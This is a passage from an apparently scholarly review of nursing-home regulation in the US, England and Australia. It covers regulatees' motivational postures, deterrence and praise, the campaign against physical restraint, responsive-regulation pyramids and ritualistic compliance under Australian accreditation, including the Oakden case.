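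The researchers also looked at how compliance had changed by the next inspection. Disengagement was associated with worsening compliance whatever the inspectors did. Resistance was associated with improvement when either the director saw the inspectors as cooperative or the inspectors judged intervention unnecessary. The second result is hard to interpret, because inspectors probably left a home alone when they already had reason to expect improvement.

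### Why resisters often come round and the disengaged often don't

A resistant director argues with the inspectors in the exit conference or complains to their superiors, so the inspectors learn what the objection is and can explain their reasoning or change the rating. Braithwaite and colleagues found that resisters often lost these arguments but sometimes won them. Once resisters saw that an inspector was willing to admit a mistake, they became more willing to accept the inspector's view on other matters.

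Valerie Braithwaite's research on taxpayers supports the same conclusion. Resistant taxpayers who felt officials had treated them fairly later complied better than those who felt unfairly treated, and feeling trusted by the authority had a similar effect. Neither had this effect on those who dismissed the authority altogether, presumably because they didn't care what officials thought of them.

Regulators also have fewer ways to influence the disengaged. In the 1980s the researchers met a number of matrons in small English and Australian homes who had withdrawn from the industry's discussions about quality as well as from their dealings with inspectors. Some of these matrons were alcoholic or depressed. A director of nursing in New South Wales said that people from the backward homes stayed away from professional meetings "because they are embarrassed".

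Her explanation does not quite fit the survey's description of people who no longer care. Someone who is embarrassed that a home falls short of the standards presumably still accepts them to some extent, and might respond if an inspector or a colleague offered help without humiliating them. The survey result suggests that such help is less likely to work in general, but people may disengage for more than one reason.

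Braithwaite and colleagues see little alternative to removing disengaged managers who cannot be won over. Ordinary threats do not work well on people who dismiss an authority, but in Valerie Braithwaite's tax data, some do respond if they come to believe the regulator is able and willing to shut them down.

Disengagement may be the most common posture among care assistants in American nursing homes. Braithwaite and colleagues attribute it to poverty, racism and having no say in running the home. Removing disengaged assistants is no answer, because nobody could dismiss the whole workforce, so they would give the assistants better prospects and more of a voice. The Australian survey covered only directors of nursing, and the account of care assistants comes from observation and conversations during the fieldwork.

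American nursing-home chains discouraged their managers from resisting. Some taped exit conferences so they could correct managers who had argued with inspectors. This may help explain why homes so rarely disputed deficiencies they thought were wrong. The chains' approach also prevented arguments that might have persuaded one side or the other, and training managers not to resist can turn them into ritualists.

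### Expected punishment

The same project tested how far directors responded to the threat of punishment. Braithwaite and Makkai asked them to imagine that a home continually failed six standards. Directors estimated the chance that the federal government would find out, the chance that it would then impose each of its three sanctions, and how severe each would be. At the time, those sanctions were stopping payment for new residents, withholding the annual increase in a home's funding and cutting off the funding entirely. The researchers also asked about prosecution and other action by the state government.

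For each sanction, they multiplied the three answers, and then added up the results:

expected cost of breaking the rules = sum of (chance of detection × chance of the sanction × severity)

Suppose two directors both expect a 60 per cent chance of detection and both rate the severity of losing payments for new residents at 50. One thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government would impose this penalty, and the other thinks 40 per cent. The expected severity is 0.6 × 0.1 × 50 = 3 for the first director and 0.6 × 0.4 × 50 = 12 for the second. If deterrence works this way, the second director's home should comply better.

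The total expected cost did not explain compliance, whether the researchers used official ratings or the directors' own reports. Multiplying detection, punishment and severity together can hide an effect, since a director who expects no sanction gets a total of zero however likely detection seems. The researchers therefore also entered the three terms separately, and this analysis gave partial support for an effect of detection alone.

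The researchers then looked for groups in which punishment might matter more. Punishment did not have a significantly stronger effect in profit-making homes, or among directors who owned their nursing homes, thought about sanctions more often or believed less in the standards. It was also no more effective where compliance was cheap.

An effect was more likely to show up in these homes than in a large company, where a boss may fear a fine but have little control over the employees who break the rules. The homes had about 40 employees on average, and 76 per cent of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most decisions that mattered.

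The directors' estimates were less reliable. A minority told interviewers that they were only guessing, and random guesses make a real effect harder to detect. The study found that directors who expected more punishment did not run more compliant homes, but because all of them worked under the same inspection system, it cannot show what would happen if the government abolished its sanctions.

Makkai and Braithwaite again found partial support for the idea that expecting detection improves compliance when they followed homes between 1988 and 1990. Valerie Braithwaite adds that threats worked on directors with little emotional involvement but backfired on those who described themselves as hot-tempered and slow to calm down. The 1991 article had found no significant difference between calm and emotional directors, so her evidence presumably comes from the later data.

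### Praise, trust and disapproval

Praise had a more consistent effect than threats. Homes inspected by teams that used a lot of praise complied better afterwards, even when Makkai and John Braithwaite controlled for other factors. Braithwaite and colleagues distinguish praise from the bonuses that Illinois paid. Managers can plan to earn a bonus, whereas they are less likely to see praise as an attempt at control. The researchers think praise works by confirming managers' image of themselves as responsible people. They also approved of somewhat more formal praise, such as New York's press releases naming homes with no deficiencies.

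*Trust and Compliance* (John Braithwaite, 1994) reports a similar result for trust. It used inspections of the 410 homes and interviews with their directors to examine whether a regulator's trust creates goodwill, and found that compliance improved more where there was a perception of trust. But inspectors also acted with more distrust towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so part of the association could mean that inspectors were good at recognising which homes deserved trust.

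Neither finding means that inspectors should overlook faults. The disapproving but respectful teams practised reintegrative shaming, in which the inspector condemns what someone did and then accepts the person back. Their homes improved, while those of the stigmatising teams got worse. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* also included a third group of teams, whose members believed in being tolerant and understanding when a home broke the rules. The results for the homes they visited fell between those of the other two groups.

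The tolerant teams did less well than the disapproving ones, which suggests that being nice to the staff was not enough. Apparently homes improved most when inspectors told staff plainly that the care was not good enough and still treated them as people who could put it right.

These comparisons have a statistical weakness. Each team inspected many homes, and its members may have differed from other teams in experience or skill as well as in attitude. The number of separate tests of an attitude is therefore closer to the number of teams than of homes. A trial that randomly assigned teams to training in different approaches would be more convincing.

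### How well the typology holds up

Directors described their own attitudes, and most people would rather sound committed than disengaged. This may be one reason why commitment and capitulation were more common than the other two postures. It is less likely to explain the link between postures and compliance, because inspectors rated the homes. During fieldwork, the researchers also saw plenty of behaviour that fits the postures, but those who interpreted it had devised the postures themselves.

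One person can hold several postures at once. Braithwaite and colleagues give the example of a nurse under police investigation for abusing a resident. She tells everybody how strongly she believes in gentle care. She also resents the interrogation, looks for ways to discredit the witness, thinks about leaving the industry and would quickly accept a deal if the police offered one. All five postures have become stronger in her, so calling her simply a resister or a game-player would be misleading.

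In the tax surveys, Valerie Braithwaite asked Australians how far they agreed with 29 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. She based the statements partly on ones that had worked in earlier studies. One statement measuring commitment was "Paying tax is the right thing to do", and one measuring resistance was "It's important not to let the tax office push you around".

| Posture | Statements | Average score | Reliability |
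|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 8 | 3.85 | 0.82 |
| Capitulation | 5 | 3.40 | 0.63 |
| Resistance | 6 | 3.18 | 0.68 |

All three averages are above the midpoint of 3. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.54 for each posture. If the scores were normally distributed, about 94 per cent of people were above the midpoint on commitment and 63 per cent on resistance, so at least 57 per cent were above it on both. Most people seem to have thought that they ought to pay tax and also stand up to the tax office.

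Some of the overlap may come from the wording of the survey statements. One statement used to measure resistance was that the tax office will get tough with people who don't cooperate. A committed taxpayer could agree with that simply because they believe it is true.

The reliability figures show how consistent the answers are within each group of statements, with 1 as the maximum. Researchers often look for at least 0.7, and capitulation and resistance fall slightly short. With five statements, a reliability of 0.63 implies an average correlation of only about 0.25 between pairs of statements.

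The statements on capitulation are also an imperfect measure of ritualism. They mostly concern whether the tax office will treat people decently if they cooperate or admit a mistake, and none is about whether the person has lost sight of what taxes are for. Somebody could agree with all five and still care a great deal about public services. Researchers could better identify ritualists by looking for people who score high on capitulation and low on commitment, or by asking people directly what they think a rule is meant to achieve.

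*Taxation threat motivational postures and responsive regulation*, a later study of taxpayers, looked for the feelings behind the postures. It compared 3,253 randomly selected Australian taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax authority. Three ways of coping contributed to the postures in both groups: thinking morally, feeling oppressed and taking control. All three were significantly stronger in the group in conflict. People in a dispute with a regulator can apparently think more about right and wrong as well as feel more resentment. But the comparison does not show that the disputes caused these feelings, since people who already felt strongly may have been more likely to get into one.

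A more recent test suggests that attitudes are only weakly related to compliance. Hauptman, Žmuk and Dečman (2024), in *Tax governance in compliance*, found that more defiant taxpayers were less inclined to comply voluntarily (r = –0.149) and more accepting of tax evasion (r = 0.229). If these are ordinary correlations, defiance accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in voluntary compliance and 5 per cent of the variation in attitudes to evasion. They found no significant link between defiance and enforced compliance (compliance under pressure from the authority). This makes some sense, because a person who pays only under pressure may resent it or may have given in. But Hauptman and colleagues treated defiance as one posture, so they did not test whether resisters behave differently from people who have disengaged.

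## Inspection that changed care in the United States and England

In the late 1980s, staff in American nursing homes restrained about 42 per cent of residents, often by tying them into beds or chairs. By about 2006, the recorded figure was 4 per cent. Braithwaite and colleagues count this decline among the most dramatic improvements in American care during their study. It is also the main counterexample to their account of American ritualism, because inspectors who had spent years checking the paperwork on restraints helped bring it about.

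### Restraint as routine care

In 1988 the quality assurance manager of a Chicago nursing-home chain was introducing a safety programme in several homes. Staff scored each resident's risk from 0 to 11. All residents had both bed rails up, those who scored 5 to 7 also wore a restraining vest "when warranted", and those who scored 8 or more wore one at all times. When the researchers asked whether some low-risk residents might hurt themselves climbing over the rails, the manager agreed that some would be safer with the rails down, but thought it best to teach care assistants one simple rule.

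Staff usually told the researchers that restraints prevented falls and protected the home from lawsuits. A few admitted that tying up difficult residents saved time. Restraint could cause incontinence, pressure sores and muscle wasting, and by one estimate it was killing more than 200 Americans a year in 1992. An 84-year-old woman whose nurse had tied down her wrists and ankles remembered feeling "like a child placed in a corner for being bad".

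The researchers saw no residents tied up in the 54 English homes they visited. English homes were smaller and had more qualified nurses, so an American home could not simply have copied them, but they show that restraint on the American scale was avoidable.

American inspectors who checked restraints mainly looked at whether the doctor's order was up to date and whether residents were released every two hours. A home could meet both requirements and still keep nearly half its residents tied up.

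### Untie the Elderly

The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987 (OBRA) included a major reform of nursing-home regulation. According to the American Medical Association's Council on Scientific Affairs, the reforms took effect in 1990 and allowed restraints only to protect the physical safety of the resident or other residents. A doctor had to order the restraint in writing and specify how long and in what circumstances it could be used. Homes could have responded ritualistically by getting their doctors to write longer orders.

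The National Citizens' Coalition for Nursing Home Reform, an alliance of about 200 advocacy groups, led a campaign to change what homes regarded as good care. Its founder, Elma Holder, preferred to give credit to homes that had already stopped using restraints, and the coalition presented their managers at its conferences and before Congress. These homes also had a commercial reason to take part, because they could advertise themselves as restraint-free. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Untie the Elderly* records a national symposium on 4 December 1989 and describes a "groundswell of support" for eliminating restraints or greatly reducing their use.

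Industry representatives claimed that a large reduction in the use of restraints would cost a billion dollars a year, but research cited by Braithwaite and colleagues suggested otherwise. Phillips and others (1993) measured the staff time spent on 11,932 residents and found that restrained residents needed more nursing care than others, even after adjusting for differences in impairment. Tinetti and others (1990) found that serious injuries were three times as common among residents whom staff kept restrained all the time as among those they left unrestrained. Staff may well have restrained people who were already likely to fall, so these comparisons don't prove that removing restraints saves money or prevents injuries. But they made the billion-dollar claim hard to defend. The fear of lawsuits was also mistaken, since more families had won cases over residents who strangled in restraints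 than over residents who fell because they weren't restrained.

Some states treated the campaign as a competition. The head of Florida's inspection agency announced that she wanted a restraint-free state, held seminars with the industry and publicised each improvement as the restraint rate fell from 44 to 37 and then to 22.5 per cent. In Georgia, the industry association sent every home an annual letter comparing its use of restraints with other homes', and gave certificates to those that got below 10 per cent.

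Campaigners later criticised the states that lagged behind. California had resisted OBRA after the industry argued that changes such as the restraint rules would be too expensive. In 1991 its homes were still restraining over 68 per cent of residents, but by 2001 the median Californian home restrained 2 per cent.

### From nattering to confrontation

During a 1989 inspection, an inspector told a nurse that a resident didn't need to be restrained. The nurse replied that the doctor thought the resident might fall. The inspector was clearly unconvinced but walked on, and the resident stayed tied up. Braithwaite and colleagues call this "nattering", a term borrowed from the psychologist Gerald Patterson for repeated mild disapproval that has no consequences.

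After 1990 inspectors became more persistent. "I don't care how many doctors orders you have," one told a home in 1993, adding that it had not made a convincing case for using a restraint. Inspectors kept pressing until the nurses telephoned the doctor. By the end of the visit, the administrator could usually report that the doctor had cancelled the order or that staff planned to reduce the restraint gradually, and the team then wrote no deficiency.

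In 1989, inspectors accepted a doctor's order as sufficient reason to restrain a resident. By 1993, they asked whether the order was justified and what else the staff had tried. They also told managers how respected homes nearby cared for residents without restraints, and explained that restraint increased the risk of a lawsuit. They were patient about other parts of OBRA. Two years after its introduction, some still told homes that they would overlook certain problems that year but cite them the next.

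### How far restraint fell

A letter from CMS and the study *Risk Factors for Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* give further figures.

| Source | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 42% in the late 1980s | 4% in about 2006 |
| Council on Scientific Affairs | About 41% before the 1990 rules | About 20% some years later |
| *Risk Factors for Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* | 36% in 1990 | 26% in 1993 and 17% in 1996 |
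| CMS | 21.1% in 1991 | Under 5% in 2007 |

The sources differ on how quickly restraint use fell. If CMS is right, it had already halved about a year after the new rules took effect. The *Risk Factors* study puts the halving around 1996. Its first two figures come from 268 homes in ten states and its last from a national survey of more than 800 homes, so the change in samples may explain some of the difference.

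Homes supply much of the federal data themselves, and some may have under-reported restraints. In the later federal check described earlier, homes left out 43 per cent of serious falls. If they had left out the same share of restrained residents, the true rate in 2006 would have been about 7 per cent instead of 4. If the rate had not changed since the 1980s, homes would have had to leave out nine in every ten restrained residents. That is hard to believe, because any inspector or visitor can see a person tied to a chair. The researchers also saw restraint halve during their own visits in the early 1990s.

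Sceptics suspected that homes were replacing physical restraints with drugs. Braithwaite and colleagues reject this because antipsychotic prescriptions also halved after the campaign began. Antidepressant prescriptions rose, but most experts welcomed that because homes had often left depression untreated. *Mental Illness and Nursing Home Reform*, which reviewed research published up to 1997, also found that antipsychotic use and physical restraint appeared to have fallen.

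This makes it unlikely that drugs explain the decline in the 1990s. The later antipsychotic figures are less reliable because homes could remove residents from the count by recording a diagnosis of schizophrenia. None of these figures measures how well residents lived after staff stopped restraining them.

### Law, campaign or evidence

Braithwaite and colleagues credit the campaign with most of the fall in restraint. Formal enforcement against nursing homes peaked in 1989 and then fell almost continuously for eight years, while restraint kept falling. Inspectors also cited far fewer deficiencies for restraint than in the 1980s. If penalties had driven the change, one would expect enforcement to have increased, at least at first.

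This is good evidence against a simple deterrence explanation, but it doesn't show that the law was unimportant. Inspectors find less to cite when homes restrain fewer people. A federal rule also puts an inspector in a much stronger position to challenge a doctor's order, even if she never uses it to punish anyone. LTCCC (2018) credits both the 1987 law and the growing consensus against restraint, which it describes the law as crystallising.

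Healy and Braithwaite (2006) offer a third explanation in *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation*. They write that homes had to identify their biggest quality problems, choose one to improve each year, and measure the results. Restraint was an obvious choice, and they credit managers' creativity in finding alternatives, rather than a "command and control" rule. But homes could comply ritualistically with the requirement to choose a problem. The 2007 book reports that within a few years of OBRA, inspectors normally checked only that a home's quality committee had the right members and met regularly.

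All the states had the same federal law, yet Florida changed early and California late, which suggests that local leadership affected the pace. California eventually changed too, so a national factor must also have contributed. It could have been the law, the national campaign or the research, whose effects are hard to separate. Holder's coalition had negotiated shared positions on the reforms with industry and professional groups before Congress passed them, and the same people then campaigned to put them into practice. Some of the research, including the large study of staff time, appeared only after the decline had begun.

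### How English inspectors got results with little power

English inspectors in the 1980s and early 1990s had much less formal power than American ones. Local health authorities employed roughly one full-time inspector for every 20 homes and mostly gave inspectors no training. Day and Klein found only six nursing homes in the country that had lost their registration over two years in the mid-1980s. Owners could appeal to a tribunal, and their trade association said it had backed 40 appeals in four years without losing one. Inspectors pointed out that many of these had ended in a compromise.

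Inspectors made up for this by bringing in other people. One health authority worked through the following steps when a home failed to fix a serious problem:

1. The inspector visited and tried to solve the problem cooperatively.
2. The inspector came back to check.
3. The authority sent a stern letter.
4. The trade association's own inspector visited to give a second opinion and advice.
5. The authority's senior managers called the owner to a meeting.
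6. The owner had to explain to a semi-formal meeting of the authority why the home should keep its registration.
7. The authority tried to withdraw the registration.

Few cases got far. Senior managers held only three such meetings in 1990, and the threat to withdraw registration was mostly bluff.

Inspectors could also put pressure on homes through other organisations. Homes got about a third of their referrals from hospitals that the same authority funded, so criticism from an inspector could leave beds empty. An inspector could also report a nurse to the professional registration body, or ask the fire service and environmental health officers to visit. Some inspectors kept returning, every day if necessary, until the owner gave in, which one called the "dripping tap technique".

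Banks became important later, once inspection reports were public. A bank that noticed a home getting deeper into debt would read the reports, then ask the inspector how serious the problems were. If it called in a receiver, a firm that specialised in rescuing failing homes might take over, improve the care and sell the home at a profit. Owners knew this could happen and often sold first. Braithwaite and colleagues report that more homes closed or changed hands in this way than through formal deregistration.

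They argue that this approach leaves less room for ritualism. A hospital or a senior official is unlikely to go to much trouble over a missing signature, so the inspector has to show that residents are getting poor care. This is convincing for hospitals, which send their own patients to the home, but less so for banks. A lender worries about any report that threatens its loan, including one that is bad because of poor paperwork.

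The researchers often saw English inspectors bring about improvements, and they thought ritualistic compliance was less common in England than in the United States. Research on American workplaces makes it plausible that inspectors who can impose only small penalties still achieve something. Scholz and Gray (1990) found that safety inspections seemed to reduce accidents even though expected penalties were trivial and the average fine was about $37.

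It is harder to say how much inspection contributed to the quality of English care. The researchers would rather have grown old in the English homes than in the American ones. But the average British home had 29 beds, compared with nearly 100 in the United States, and its staff knew residents better. English inspectors also tolerated terrible food and seldom insisted on residents' committees. They did not watch nurses treat pressure sores, because they considered it an invasion of privacy, so they could have missed bad ones.

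The informal methods could be unfair as well. Some authorities kept lists of nurses whom homes should not employ, and the researchers wondered how a nurse could clear her name. Many authorities refused to register homes above 30 or 40 beds, with no legal right to do so. Bluffing worked on small owners but not on chains with lawyers. One authority backed down when a dispute threatened to set a national precedent at the tribunal. Its inspector said he had taken the job "to play village cricket, not to open the batting for England".

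### The two pyramids

Braithwaite and colleagues wanted to combine American enforcement powers with the English inspectors' flexibility, so they proposed a form of responsive regulation. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and closure at the top, because most cases should end at the base and very few should reach the top. They add a second pyramid for building on what a home does well.

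| Level | Enforcement pyramid | Strengths pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Education and persuasion about a problem | Education and persuasion about a strength |
| Next | Shame for inaction | Informal praise for progress |
| Higher | Sanctions to deter | A prize or grant |
| Higher still | Tougher sanctions | Larger prizes or grants |
| Top | Closure | A top national award |

Persuasion comes first because it is cheaper and more respectful, and because people accept punishment more readily when the regulator has already tried to reason with them. It also works better when a home believes that ignoring it will inevitably lead to something worse. Healy and Braithwaite add that every escalation should be reversible, so that a home always has a reason to start cooperating.

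In the pyramid, the regulator's response depends on what the home does about the problem, whereas the American grid of mandatory sanctions tied it to the deficiency. The regulator can also escalate as the English did, by bringing in more organisations instead of imposing heavier penalties.

The authors keep rewards in a separate strengths pyramid. Prizes go to homes that do something exceptionally well, and grants go mainly to weak homes that have already begun to improve. The authors think this arrangement removes the moral hazard of paying homes that ignore persuasion. Homes would still be tempted to fake results, as the Illinois bonuses showed, and the authors accept that prizes might go to the homes best at fixing their results. They would therefore want independent evidence, such as a survey of residents by an outside consultant.

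### One failing home

In a hypothetical home with 50 residents, 20 spend most of the day tied into chairs upstairs. The inspectors ask why, and the director of nursing shows them 20 doctors' orders. They ask what else the staff have tried, and put her in touch with a home that has stopped using restraints. She agrees to release five residents within a month and to review the other 15. If she does, the inspectors stay at the base of the enforcement pyramid and keep talking to her.

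Suppose instead that the inspectors return and find all 20 residents still tied up and a new restraint policy in a folder. They report this at the exit conference, in front of the staff and the residents' representatives, and publish the finding. If nothing changes, the regulator fines the home or stops it from admitting new residents, and warns the local hospital. It may then make the owner replace the managers, and as a last resort it closes the home. Until then, the home can return to the base by releasing residents, but not by writing another policy.

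How quickly the inspectors escalate depends on the director's posture. If she resists, she may argue that two of the residents really will fall, and the inspectors should listen because she could be right. If she is disengaged, more discussion will probably achieve little, so they have more reason to escalate quickly.

Meanwhile, the inspectors notice that nobody downstairs is tied up, because the activities organiser takes restless residents for a walk after lunch. They praise her and ask whether the staff upstairs could try the same thing. Once those staff have released a few people, the home can apply for a grant to train the night shift. If it releases all 20 and an outside assessor confirms this, it can compete for a prize, and other homes can visit to see how it was done. The regulator can use both pyramids at once, so it might fine the home for tying up residents upstairs while praising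 the work downstairs.

Closing a home means moving frail people, so regulators are reluctant to do it, and owners know this. The threat of closure, the most severe sanction, may therefore be less credible than the theory requires. Forcing a change of managers or owners partly solves this problem because the residents can stay.

The strengths pyramid could produce its own rituals. Under the proposal, a home would fail its inspection if it could not name the strengths and weaknesses it was working on and say how it was measuring progress. A home that had learned to write easy care-plan goals could presumably write suitable lists of both. Inspectors would still have to find out whether anything had changed for residents.

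### Parker's compliance trap

Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, raised a political objection to responsive regulation in 2006. *The “Compliance” Trap* starts from an older difficulty, the deterrence trap. To deter a company that thinks only about money, the fine has to satisfy:

fine > gain from breaking the rule ÷ chance of detection and conviction

If a company gains $1 million by breaking the law and has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught and convicted, the fine must exceed $100 million to deter it. A fine that large might bankrupt the company and put innocent employees out of work. A responsive regulator can avoid this by combining a smaller penalty with the message that the conduct was morally wrong. Managers who accept that message may comply without the threat of such a large fine.

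A regulator faces the compliance trap when it lacks political support for that moral message. It can go easy on companies, which avoids criticism but does little to improve compliance. It can bring more formal cases and fall back into the deterrence trap. Or it can keep insisting that the conduct is wrong, but business leaders may then feel unfairly treated and persuade politicians to restrain the regulator.

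Braithwaite and colleagues reply that nursing-home regulation has largely escaped this trap. Business leaders once mobilised politicians against tough inspectors, but politicians learned that they could suffer too if voters blamed them for the neglect of frail old people. Braithwaite's team also sees resistance as less of a problem than Parker does, because people who object openly can be won over and challenging a regulator is healthy in a democracy. Nursing-home inspectors also return every year, so they have time to build a relationship, whereas Parker's evidence came from occasional enforcement cases. Parker also regards this difference as critical.

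The reply works for nursing homes mainly because hardly anyone would defend neglecting their residents, so it leaves much of Parker's point unanswered for regulators whose rules the public doesn't care about or agree with. The history of physical restraint also shows that political support may have to be built. In 1988 many nurses believed that tying residents up kept them safe, and an inspector who called it wrong would have found few allies. The campaign against restraint won those allies before inspectors began to confront homes.

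### Evidence for responsive regulation

Healy and Braithwaite say that a body of evidence supports responsive regulation in nursing homes, mines and the nuclear industry, but that nobody had yet tested it in more complex organisations such as hospitals. Much of the nursing-home evidence comes from the researchers who developed the theory. Their Australian survey linked praise and respectful disapproval to later improvements in compliance, which supports the lower levels of the pyramid better than the upper ones. The survey did not compare homes under a full pyramid with homes under another system.

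Reviews of medical research give indirect support for using several methods together. Grimshaw and others (2001) examined 41 earlier reviews, including one that covered 16 nursing-home studies. They found that a single measure, such as posting guidelines to clinicians, did not change what clinicians did, and that a combination of measures was needed. But most of the measures were ways of educating or reminding professionals, so the result is little evidence on whether sanctions should follow persuasion.

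Parker and Nielsen (2011) studied how businesses responded to Australia's competition regulator. Their findings supported the theory of responsive regulation, but only a minority of the businesses saw the regulator as responsive. A regulator can evidently include an enforcement pyramid in its policy documents without most of the companies it regulates noticing any difference. An evaluation of responsive regulation in care homes would therefore need to ask managers and residents what inspectors did, as well as examine the policy inspectors were meant to follow.

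## Australian accreditation from 1997 to the new Aged Care Act

After 1997 the Australian government replaced its 31-standard programme, then about ten years old, with accreditation, in which a separate agency certifies a home for a fixed period and expects it to keep improving. Most of the people inspected under the old programme had come to approve of it. When Braithwaite and colleagues asked 405 directors of nursing about their first inspection, 70 per cent said it had made them keener to improve care and 3 per cent said it had discouraged them. Residents had also gained more of a say. In Queensland, the estimated share of homes with a residents' committee rose from 3 per cent in 1986 to 90 per cent in 1991.

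### Why the government replaced its inspectors

The 31-standard programme never had enough money. The government had planned to inspect every home once a year but struggled to do so even once every two years. The programme's founders had wanted inspectors to interpret the standards more strictly as care improved, but by 1994 the responsible department was treating them as minimum standards, and its annual reports showed more homes complying each year. Consumer groups had turned to other causes, so hardly anyone outside the industry was monitoring the programme.

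Two industry associations were competing to be tougher on inspectors. Doug Moran, who ran the largest nursing-home chain, had set up a rival association in 1988. To keep its members, the older association asked them to complete "monitor the monitors" questionnaires and kept files on individual inspectors. Moran was also a major donor to the conservative Liberal Party, which came to power in 1996. The new government soon announced that it would abolish government inspection. Fees from the homes would pay most of the accreditation agency's costs, and each home could nominate one member of the team that inspected it. The government also stopped funding the advocacy groups that had given the industry the most trouble.

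In the first three years of accreditation, the government withdrew funding from only one of about 3,000 homes for failing the standards, while journalists kept reporting cases of neglect. The scandals helped to end the careers of three successive ministers. From about 2000, the government gave the agency more money and increased the number of unannounced visits. Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that the industry's influence badly weakened regulation, but only for a few years.

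### How accreditation worked

The agency judged homes on 44 "expected outcomes" under four standards, which covered management, health and personal care, residents' lifestyle, and the building. Inspectors rated each outcome as met or not met. A home that wanted to renew its accreditation first assessed itself. Two or three inspectors read the self-assessment and visited on a date the home knew in advance. The visit ran much as before, from a tour of the building to an exit conference. The director of nursing usually named residents who would be good to talk to.

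In 2005, 92 per cent of homes received the full three years of accreditation. Inspectors made shorter visits between accreditations, and by 2006, 28 per cent of these visits were unannounced. When the researchers arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney in 2005, they found staff spraying the whole home with scent to cover the smell of urine.

If a home failed an outcome, the agency gave it a timetable for improvement and visited more often. If the home still failed, or put residents at serious risk, the agency referred it to the federal health department. The department could stop paying for new residents or make the home take on an adviser, usually an outstanding director of nursing. It imposed sanctions on 12 homes in the 2005 financial year. Over a decade, it closed three homes by withdrawing their approval.

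The main new idea was "continuous improvement". Inspectors were supposed to ask whether a home had a system for producing good results, whether staff used it and whether it worked. The home had to provide the evidence. To check privacy, for example, inspectors had previously watched whether staff knocked before entering a bedroom. Now they also looked at surveys to see whether a growing share of residents felt that staff respected their privacy.

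### Part ritual, part real

Braithwaite and colleagues thought this system was beginning to improve care, though much of it was ritual. Their best example of progress was pain management. Inspectors under the earlier programme had passed 94 per cent of homes on this, but the researchers believed they had seen residents suffering needlessly. Accreditation pushed homes to bring in consultants who could measure pain, using methods that included scales based on simple signs staff could observe. Homes could then track changes in residents' pain and train staff accordingly.

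Consultants also compared homes on measures such as wound infections and psychotropic drug use, so a home could learn that its figures were unusually high. But the researchers thought some consultants were charlatans. The agency claimed that a home's result for continuous improvement predicted its other results better than any other outcome did, but it would not give the researchers the numbers.

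The ritual centred on the log in which each home listed its improvements. Some entries were only repairs, such as fixing a loose handrail. One director of nursing kept a list of improvements at the front of her notebook and saved a second list, at the back, for the next visit. The researchers also heard of homes letting something get worse so that they could improve it later. Inspectors took part too. One who was running out of time told a home that she needed three improvements under a particular heading, and another offered to count a new gardener as an improvement.

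A good inspector could still look beyond the paperwork. During a short visit in 2005, an inspector noticed an old dressing curling at the edges, and the resident said that no nurse had checked the wound since the dressing was put on. Only one other resident had a wound, so the inspector checked that resident's records and those of a resident who had recently died. In all three cases, staff had failed to track the wound in the care plan and progress notes. The acting director of nursing was so upset that she told the inspector to "eat it". The inspector calmly kept collecting evidence and found the home non-compliant.

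The managers insisted they had only forgotten to write things down. Besides reading the files, the inspector had seen the dressing and talked to the resident. But most of her evidence concerned records, and she did not establish that any of the wounds had healed badly as a result. Even an inspector who starts with a resident's physical condition may have to prove the case from documents.

### How nearly every home came to pass

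The agency's figures showed little sign of trouble. *Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes* (Carnell and Paterson, 2017) reports that 64 per cent of homes met all 44 outcomes in 2000, 92 per cent in 2006 and 97.8 per cent in 2015. Under the earlier programme, the average home had met only 23 of 31 standards.

Some of this increase may have come from better care, but the agency also had reasons to report high figures. One of its official targets was for 94 per cent of homes to be compliant at any time, and its 2004–05 annual report gave a figure of 98.7 per cent. Braithwaite and colleagues found that the agency had counted homes as compliant if they failed an inspection but later fixed the problem. In the latest accreditation round before their book, inspectors found no failures in 89 per cent of homes. Inspectors generally did not record a fault if the home corrected it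 during their visit.

Some inspectors told the researchers that supervisors had overruled their findings of non-compliance without explanation. In one home, all three inspectors privately agreed that the care was poor, then reported no faults at the exit conference and praised what they had liked. Because failures were rare, even one could have serious consequences for a home. One nurse worried that her home might lose the chance to open new beds because of a single failure.

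### Oakden

The South Australian government ran the Oakden Older Persons Mental Health Service, which cared for people with severe dementia and other mental illnesses. Two of its wards, Makk and McLeay, became federally funded nursing-home wards in 1998. Carnell, a former politician, and Paterson, a New Zealand health law professor, reviewed how the federal regulator had dealt with the two wards.

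| Date | Outcomes met | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 18 of 44 | The department imposed sanctions, and two nurse advisers started work |
| March 2008 | 30 of 44 | The agency revoked accreditation, then restored it for six months |
| August 2008 | 44 of 44 | The agency renewed accreditation for about six months |
| February 2010 | 44 of 44 | The inspectors recommended two years of accreditation, and the agency gave three |
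| February 2013 | 44 of 44 | Three more years |
| February 2016 | 44 of 44 | Three more years |

The early improvement was uneven. The nurse advisers resigned after less than a month because they doubted that the staff were willing to change. In February 2008 a resident died after an incident with another resident, whom police charged with murder. Once the wards had met every requirement and received three years of accreditation, the agency rarely visited. In 2014 its inspectors came once, the minimum under government policy. They had noted problems with medication in 2011 and 2012 and with pain management in 2013 and 2014, but no further action followed.

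In early 2016 staff gave a resident, Bob Spriggs, ten times his prescribed dose of a drug. He also went to hospital with unexplained bruises. His family complained to state officials, who did not tell the federal regulators. The regulators learned of the case from an ABC news report in January 2017. South Australia's chief psychiatrist, Aaron Groves, was already investigating, and the state closed the wards that June.

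Groves and his team found that staff had restrained residents unlawfully, probably for their own convenience or as punishment. Staff had also left distressed people lying on the floor, which they recorded as "floor time". Groves concluded that Oakden had become better at producing the documents inspectors wanted and at making sure staff knew what to say, but no better at providing care.

His team read clinical records going back in some cases to 2005 and found no appreciable change in residents' clinical outcomes, although over the same period Oakden had gone from meeting 18 of the 44 accreditation outcomes to meeting all of them. This is the clearest evidence of ritualism in the Australian case, because it compares a home's inspection results with its care over several years. The inspectors may have prompted fixes to some urgent dangers in 2008, and old records can miss such changes. But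 that does not easily explain how wards with such persistent problems passed four full audits in a row after 2008.

### What Carnell and Paterson concluded

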